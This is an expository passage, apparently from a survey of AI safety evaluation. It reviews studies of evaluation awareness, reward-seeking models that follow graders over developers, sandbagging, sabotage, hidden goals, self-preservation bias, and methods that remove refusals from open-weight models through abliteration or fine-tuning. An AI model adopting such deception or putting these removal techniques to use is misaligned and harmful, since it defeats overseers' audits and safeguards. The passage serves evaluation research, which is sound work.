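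If a model behaves more harmfully when it no longer recognises that it is being tested, the original test probably made it look safer than it is. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering the model against this recognition increased misbehaviour in some scenarios designed to elicit it.

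Other results are harder to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 33.2% of one Qwen model's answers showed a bias towards its own survival. Steering the model's recognition of the test lowered this to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. If the model had been hiding the bias because it recognized the test, suppressing that recognition should have raised the figure. The results varied a lot, so the drops may be partly due to chance, but steering in either direction may also disturb a model's answers.

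Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified 5,000 units inside QwQ that behaved differently when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their normal average. The model then almost never wrote that it was being tested, while doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect. But the model also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had never mentioned a test. The loss of written statements about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

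The reason is that some of the same units help the model refuse. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let r be a vector of length 1 in the direction associated with refusal. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r)r,

which removes the part of the change that acts on refusal directly. This restored about half of the lost refusals and kept written recognition suppressed. A tester who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that the model refused less because it no longer thought it was in a test, when about half of the drop came from weakening refusal itself. The other half could reflect silent recognition or further overlaps that nobody has identified.

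### Models that side with their grader

A model might also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Such a model would pass any test in which the grader and the developer want the same thing, so testers have to create cases where they want different things. They could state the grader's wishes in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the setup as contrived and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

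Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, these are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the copies can't imitate an example. The difference in behaviour between the copies then shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leaders.

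In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between breaking that promise and leaving a coding task unfinished. The models tested were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
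| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify records. Later versions followed the grader more on harmless matters of coding style, but their choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better. The method also gave sensible results on a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

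Training a model against a bad behaviour may teach it little beyond what graders check for. Højmark and colleagues report some early evidence of this from the anti-scheming study, where the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, so they don't show how often a released model would break a promise. The documents can also have side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because so much of their text is about honesty. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If a tester finds no gap in a new model, the model may not care what the grader wants, or it may not have absorbed the documents. A more capable model might even notice that someone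 had planted the beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have acted.

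## Checking whether training removed an ability or hid it

A model that refuses a harmful request in every test may still be able to carry it out. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Refusal training may only teach it not to use some of that knowledge, in which case anyone who gets past the refusal can still use it.

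When a model runs only on the developer's servers, classifiers and account bans can make up for some of this. Nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. Users can then run the model without filters and change the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. The company keeps its filters, but fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless.

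### Telling recovery from new learning

Testers have two main ways to look for a hidden ability. They can suppress the internal signal for refusal, the direction in the model's activations discussed in the last section, and see whether the model now answers. Suppressing the signal adds no information, so any knowledge that appears was already in the model. They can also retrain the model briefly on related or harmless material and see whether the ability returns. Those results are harder to interpret, because the retraining may itself teach the model the ability.

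In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether models had lost facts or only hidden them. They used facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They retrained a model on four fifths of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those remaining facts, so if it then gets them right, it must have kept them.

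A model that never had the knowledge provides a check on this reasoning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, and retrained a model that had never seen any of them in the same way. Its best score on the untrained birthdays was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With such a control, the share of the ability that was hidden rather than removed is roughly

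share recovered = (U − N) / (O − N),

where U is the accuracy of the safeguarded model, O that of the original model and N that of the model that never had the knowledge, all after the same retraining. Suppose these are 80%, 90% and 35%. The share recovered is then 45/55, or 82%. If the control had also reached 80%, the test would show only that the retraining was a good lesson.

Failing to recover anything is weaker evidence than a successful recovery, as with any failed attack. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different place in the model, so retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

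### What the 2024 tests found

Both of the main 2024 studies examined unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models' accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from random guessing, but accuracy did return close to its original level.

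The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. For two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, so accuracy was also below 35%, close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Recently taught facts may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so a developer who tests unlearning on made-up facts will probably overestimate how well it works on real ones.

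*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training. It used a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused to respond. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Safeguard | Before tampering | After training on ten unrelated examples | After suppressing the internal signal |
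|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model much about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived. RMU, then one of the strongest unlearning methods, was the easiest of the three to reverse. Some of the lower figures in the table are weaker evidence, though. *Deep Ignorance*, which used the same test, reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. NPO's 45.1% could therefore come from a model that had got better at guessing on multiple-choice tests without recovering any biology.

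### Defences meant to survive tampering

Later defences try to stop attackers from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. TAR simulates such attacks during training so that the model will still refuse harmful requests after a real one. SEAM tries to make harmful retraining damage the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, mainly by suppressing refusal without retraining.

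| Model | Harmful answers before the attack | After, best of 96 edits | After, one edit chosen in advance | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 85% | not reported | 68.0% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% | 63.0% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% | 47.4% |

The "best of 96" column counts a request as a success if any of 96 differently edited models answered it, so the single-edit column is the fairer comparison. SEAM also fails in that column. TAR does much better, but the model with TAR scored about 21 points lower on general knowledge. Few developers would release a model with that much damage, and some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less able to give useful answers in general.

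TAR's results also varied widely. In a second experiment with the same model and test set, Kuo and colleagues suppressed refusal and got harmful answers to 83% of requests with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with no defence. On another set of requests, the model with TAR gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack, compared with 7% for the original model.

These defences were built to stop fine-tuning on harmful examples. That attack succeeded 77% of the time with no defence, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. TAR lowered the success rate by about 26 points, while SEAM had almost no effect. Neither would stop an attacker who could choose between the two attacks.

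### Building safety into pretraining

Developers apply all of these safeguards after the model has acquired the knowledge. They can instead change the pretraining data, either to make refusal harder to remove or to prevent the model from learning the knowledge.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested the first idea on versions of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, whose pretraining used different combinations of safety measures. These included removing unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, tagging harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. Abliteration means editing a model to suppress refusal. Before the edit, the version with rewritten text but no tags or refusals refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it answered many of them afterwards. Refusals fell least in the version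 that combined all the measures.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that spreading safety across several kinds of training data makes it harder to remove, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their results fit the first conclusion, but the second is harder to support because none of their pretraining versions used refusals alone, and the one that added refusals to rewritten text held up fairly well. The test also used only 50 harmful requests and counted refusals, not useful answers. It applied one fixed kind of edit, which had no effect on Qwen3, a model with no special safety pretraining. A stronger edit might have narrowed the differences between versions.

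*Deep Ignorance* tested the second idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Attackers could undo earlier defences in a few hundred steps or fewer.

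Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. It did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A customer who fine-tunes a model on company documents could therefore accidentally undo circuit breaking, but not filtering.

Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by reducing this effect, but no combination of methods resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to comply, which a model can pick up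 from almost anywhere. In other teams' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by also training the model to predict some of the removed text badly, at intervals throughout pretraining. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much retraining a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens of retraining after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with the added training.

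That is a twentyfold improvement. The improvement grew with model size and was only threefold in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The results of the longer attacks were more encouraging, because the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one when the attacks ended. Glarou and Jaggi tested only retraining, so nobody knows how well the method would work against an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

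### A dispute about filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the models' weights happen to be written down. The same model can be written in many ways that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Take a toy model whose output is the product of two weights, a and b. With a = b = 1 the output is 1, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is also 1. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the output, so one small step moves the output by an amount proportional to

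a² + b².

This is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second version learns 50 times as fast. The number of steps an attacker needs therefore depends partly on the notation. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in a single step.

They then rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way, without changing their answers, and retrained them for 293 steps. On the questions used in the attack, the filtered model reached 58.5% in its original form and 69.3% when rewritten, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

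A model can memorize questions it trains on, so scores on questions it didn't train on are better evidence of recovered knowledge. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3%, and the rewritten filtered model 54.0%. Rewriting closed more than half of the gap. The remaining six points could be chance, since each model had only three runs, or a real benefit of filtering. The comparison also gives the attacker a faster version of the filtered model but only the original unfiltered model, so a fair estimate of what filtering adds would use the fastest version of each.

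Rosati and colleagues go too far in suggesting that filtering may give little or no resistance, since a result from 293 steps of one kind of training can't overturn a result from attacks of up to 10,000 steps of another kind. But they are right to object to treating step counts as a guarantee, and their objection also applies to the twentyfold figure from Glarou and Jaggi. A tester who reports how long a safeguard survives retraining should first let the attacker choose the form of the model that learns fastest.

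### Whether refusal is getting harder to remove

Some developers of refusal-removal tools report that older techniques increasingly fail on new models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with several methods under the same search budget and limited how much each edit could change the model's behaviour on harmless requests. He then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

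An attacker can try every method and keep the best, so the table gives the lowest refusal rate that any of Young's methods reached.

| Older and newer model | Refused before editing | Lowest rate after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | 3.6%, 10.8% |
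| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | 4.7%, 18.0% |

The newer models mostly refuse more requests before editing, but their refusal is not consistently harder to remove. The choice of removal method matters at least as much as the model's age. One technique left the older OLMo refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%, but another lowered the newer model's refusal rate to 10.8%, so the first result alone would overstate the progress.

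Young ran each method only once on the larger models, and repeat runs on the two small models typically differed by several percentage points, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. Other people's edits suggest that even these rates are too high. A public edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Their average scores on ordinary tests were within a point of the originals, so they had evidently kept their general abilities, but a lower refusal rate doesn't prove that their answers were useful.

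### Defences against refusal removal

Researchers have proposed several ways to make refusal harder to edit out, but each has held up mainly against the attacks its inventors chose. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse even while the refusal signal was partly switched off. They report that this cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95%, but they explicitly left out fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested a similar defence of their own against both refusal removal and harmful fine-tuning. It reduced the success rate of refusal removal from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time, the same as without the defence. When they combined it with TAR, the rates were 67% and 43%. This was the best result in their comparison, but the rates are still far too high for the defence to be relied on.

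The broadest comparison so far comes from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They tested seven defences, including their own, against four weight edits and one prompt-level attack on eight models. Their defence, INSEP, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would try to remove. To avoid rewarding defences that simply break the model, they scored each one as

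(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusals) × knowledge kept,

where every term runs from 0 to 1 and "directness" is the share of replies that answer the question asked.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a defence called AMRA resulted in less harm than INSEP under four of the five attacks. But only about half of the model's replies with AMRA were coherent or to the point, and AMRA scored 0.42, compared with 0.47 for no defence and 0.86 for INSEP. Other models had the same problem, including one where a defence reduced harm to almost nothing by refusing 86% of harmless requests. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models.

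INSEP is the most promising of these defences, but its tests were easier than its scores suggest. The attackers estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's own training data, although Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP also held up against a separate set. They did not test fine-tuning or an adaptive attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. The knowledge is still in the model, so a developer would need results from both tests before publishing the weights.

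## Checking whether interpretability audits find real faults

Researchers can suppress a model's refusals by editing one direction in its activations, so they evidently know something about where refusal happens. Interpretability audits rely on such knowledge, but they can still mislead a developer. Auditors may credit a component with keeping the model safe when it doesn't, so someone has to change the component and see how the model behaves. Auditors may also find only faults that ordinary testing would have found anyway. To measure what an audit adds, someone has to plant a known fault and compare how often auditors find it with and without interpretability tools.

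### Removing part of a network

The evidence for a component's role usually starts with a correlation. For example, some units in the network are more active when the model refuses, so a researcher can use them to predict refusals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to explain why such a correlation isn't enough. If an earlier layer both activates those units and causes the refusal, the units predict refusals without causing them. A detector built on such units may not protect anyone, like the early-layer probe described above, which blocked none of 800 attack prompts.

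Ablation tests for a causal role. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, runs the same prompts again and counts how many the model still refuses. But removing almost anything can damage a network, and a damaged model may stop refusing just because it no longer follows the request. The researcher therefore also needs a matched random control, which means removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers in the same way. The effect specific to the component is then

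effect = rate(component removed) − rate(random units removed).

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on three small open models. It searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of units that can produce refusals by itself. The search selected units without changing the model's weights, favouring small sets that refused harmful requests on their own and left the rest of the network likely to comply. The resulting circuits made up less than 1% of each model. The researchers then removed the circuits and sent the models 159 harmful requests from a separate collection.

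| Model and measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, attack success | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, attack success | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The control, removing random units instead of the circuit, affected the three models differently. On Qwen, it raised attack success by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise from removing the circuit. On Llama, it cut refusals by 18 points but left attack success almost unchanged, so counting only refusals would have greatly overstated the harm. On Mistral, it made the model slightly safer. Without this control, the circuits would have looked about equally important in all three models.

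Yu and colleagues drew only one random set per model. If the circuit were no different from a random set, it would still do more damage than a single random set half the time. With n random sets, the chance that the circuit does the most damage is 1/(n + 1), so it takes 19 sets to reduce it to 5%. The gaps on Llama and Mistral are so large that more draws would probably not change the conclusion. On Qwen, another draw might have given a figure noticeably different from 64%.

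A random set of units is also an imperfect control, because the researchers found the circuit by searching for units whose removal leads to compliance. Testing on separate requests shows that the effect extends beyond the examples used in the search. But a powerful enough search might find a few units whose removal breaks almost any behaviour. A stricter control would run the same search for a behaviour that nobody expects to depend on a few units.

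The circuits aren't unique either. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same version of Llama, the circuits overlapped by an average of only 26% (shared units divided by the units in either circuit). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their units. An auditor who checked one circuit and found it intact could therefore miss damage to another. Joshi and colleagues say that an ablation supports a claim about what the change does on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. The Llama and Qwen models also had no safety training, so the results concern the weak tendency to refuse that comes from pretraining.

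The researchers then tested whether knowing the circuit was useful by limiting safety training to those units. On Llama, attack success fell from about 50% to an average of 5.5% over four runs, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random units. Training the circuit also worked better on the other two models. But on Llama, training random units was enough to get about two thirds of the improvement.

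### Components that look critical

A component that looks critical can turn out to be dispensable. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on as it writes the next one. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) ranked the heads of three models by how much attention they gave to the system prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing up to 20 of the top-ranked heads changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals, even though their attention to the prompt suggested that they carried out its instruction. Removing 20 random heads changed none.

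The heads may still play a part in refusing, since other heads may take over when they are removed. But the ranking didn't identify parts the model needs to refuse, and an audit that relied on it would have given false reassurance or false alarms.

Similar problems arise when auditors work with features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name a feature, so auditors may assume that a handful of features control a behaviour. If they do, switching them off should change the behaviour and disturb the rest of the model less than ordinary steering does.

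*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares two methods, switching off the features most closely aligned with refusal and steering against the refusal direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the result depended on which layers were steered. At every strength, steering only in the layer that contained the features produced harmful answers more often than switching the features off, by up to 29 percentage points. Switching off the features had seemed more efficient in the first comparison, where it produced harmful answers more often for the same total change to the activations, but that comparison spread the steering thinly over every layer. Switching off the features also had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but it was compared there only with steering in every layer, so those results may have the same flaw.

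Luo and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent, because switching off thousands of features often produced garbled text that an automatic grader tended to mark as unsafe. On the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, a second grader did not confirm most of the apparent jailbreaks, and the model's ability to reason had collapsed. A tester who relied on the first grader would have mistaken a broken model for a working one that no longer refused.

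### Blind audits

The best way to check whether interpretability audits find real faults is a blind audit. One team trains a fault into a model, such as a hidden goal, and may also train the model to conceal it. Other people, who don't know what the fault is, look for it with a fixed set of tools and a time limit. Only some of them get interpretability tools, and the difference in success rates measures what those tools add. This comparison is needed because auditors can be right about every component they examine and still add nothing to ordinary testing. The test should also include some models without a planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who reports a fault in every model would get a perfect score.

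*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting the scoring system used in its training. The experiment involved several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so the count alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Three successes out of four are also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and they concern a single fault.

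Auditors did much worse in a game designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their ability in tests. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and using probes on the models' activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

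The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

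Ordinary testing can be enough when a model doesn't hide its fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent tested these and two healthy versions in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly from their behaviour. The agent's summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because averaging over so many conversations hid the clearest examples. An interpretability tool could have saved the researcher some time, but it couldn't have found more saboteurs because he had already found all three.

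### Which tools added anything

Human audits are too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each copy was trained to have one fault, using either example conversations or documents describing the fault, and then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

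| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes a wide variety of inputs, so the agent doesn't have to think of them itself. None of the three looks inside the model. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their faults from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models with the same weaker training that had learned their faults from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training.

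A tool can make an audit worse by sending the auditor after false leads. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent spent its time on those. In other cases the tool gave good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

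Sparse autoencoders had their clearest success on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found this fault in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the fault in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that don't need access to the model's internals. The sparse autoencoder therefore helped the agent find a fault it usually missed with chat alone, but finding that fault didn't require interpretability. Testers should compare interpretability tools with the best available alternative, since almost any extra tool can look useful compared with chat alone.

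These results may understate how much interpretability could help a better auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help using their tools. But ten guesses is generous. All 56 models also had a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### Whether planted faults are too easy

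A tool that finds planted faults may still miss the ones that arise naturally. Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and this leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average difference in its activations,

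δ = h(after) − h(before),

at each of the first five tokens. When they added δ to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, it brought up cakes in answers to unrelated requests. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

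An audit's result can depend as much on how the fault was put into the model as on the tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on models trained directly. The rate was 16.3% when the researchers trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk, and 5.6% when that original model had been trained in one particular way. A benchmark designer's choice of training method could therefore make the same tool look fairly good or almost useless.

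Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less reliably than the earlier work had suggested. It made the quirk substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The problem also affects ordinary behavioural audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that these audits succeeded more often on models that talked more readily about their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

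*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that open models showed without planted faults, mostly on real users' requests. The researchers looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour, giving it either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions.

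One of the three describes activations in English, like the tool Anthropic used to audit Fable 5.1. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why planted faults are easier to find. If a model is hiding a secret word, the word may appear in its activations even though the conversation never mentioned it, and an auditor can notice that it is out of place. The cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks unusual.

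Discovering an unknown fault is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit, and interpretability tools might still be good at suggesting what to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the English-description tool had done this. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools help, but they show that even a correct suggestion should be compared with what an auditor would have guessed without the tool.

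Planted faults are still worth using because nobody has a complete list of the natural faults in a model, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit finds. Researchers can also make planted faults harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues did this, and they recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways. Some planted faults may even be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to fool auditors, whereas a model that developed sandbagging naturally might reveal it in its written reasoning. The objection is a strong reason to distrust high detection rates on narrowly fine-tuned models, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a tool's failures on them, since natural faults are probably no easier for that tool to find.

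### What a clean audit implies

Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 found nothing that the company considered a sign of serious misalignment. The earlier formula for failed attacks also applies to clean audits like this one, with g now the prior probability of a certain kind of fault and d the share of such faults that the audit finds. Audits can also raise false alarms, so the formula needs one more term, f, the share of healthy models that the audit wrongly flags. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

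g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a particular kind of fault before the audit, and the audit finds 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the fault, and the audit misses 80 of them. It also clears all 800 models without the fault. So 80 of the 880 models with a clean result are faulty, which means a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 9%.

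With the detection rates that Szablewski and colleagues measured, the same calculation shows that a clean result would lower the probability from 20% to about 13% if d = 41.1%, and to about 17% if d = 16.3%. For the models on which the oracle was right 5.6% of the time, a clean result would lower it only to 19%. A developer who doesn't know which of these rates applies can't tell whether the audit was useful.

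False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence, because fewer healthy models get one. If the audit in the example also flagged 30% of healthy models, the probability that a model with a clean result is faulty would be 12.5%. If it flagged 60% of them, the same share as of faulty ones, that probability would stay at 20%. The team in the sandbagging game flagged half of the faulty models and all of the healthy ones, so a clean result from that team was no reason to trust a model.

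A detection rate also applies only to a particular kind of fault. With chat alone, the agent in *AuditBench* found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. An average of the two rates would be too high for deference and too low for animal welfare. Repeating an audit helps if it missed the fault by chance. If two independent audits with d = 60% both found nothing, the probability in the example would fall to about 4%. If repeated audits always miss the same faults, it stays at 9% however many the developer runs.

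To estimate d and f for its own audit, a developer can plant the kinds of fault it worries about in copies of its model, using several training methods, and mix them with healthy copies. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent that tests models in hundreds of conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a clean result could lower a 20% probability of a fault to 14% or to 2%. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points either way would take around 80 planted faults, and the estimate would apply only to natural faults that are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

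## Measuring real-world effect and deciding on release

Jailbreak tests and interpretability audits examine the model, but harm also depends on what people do with its answers and what other help is available to them. A successful jailbreak does no extra harm if the attacker can't carry out the instructions. If the attacker can get the same help from a different chatbot, blocking the request doesn't prevent harm either.

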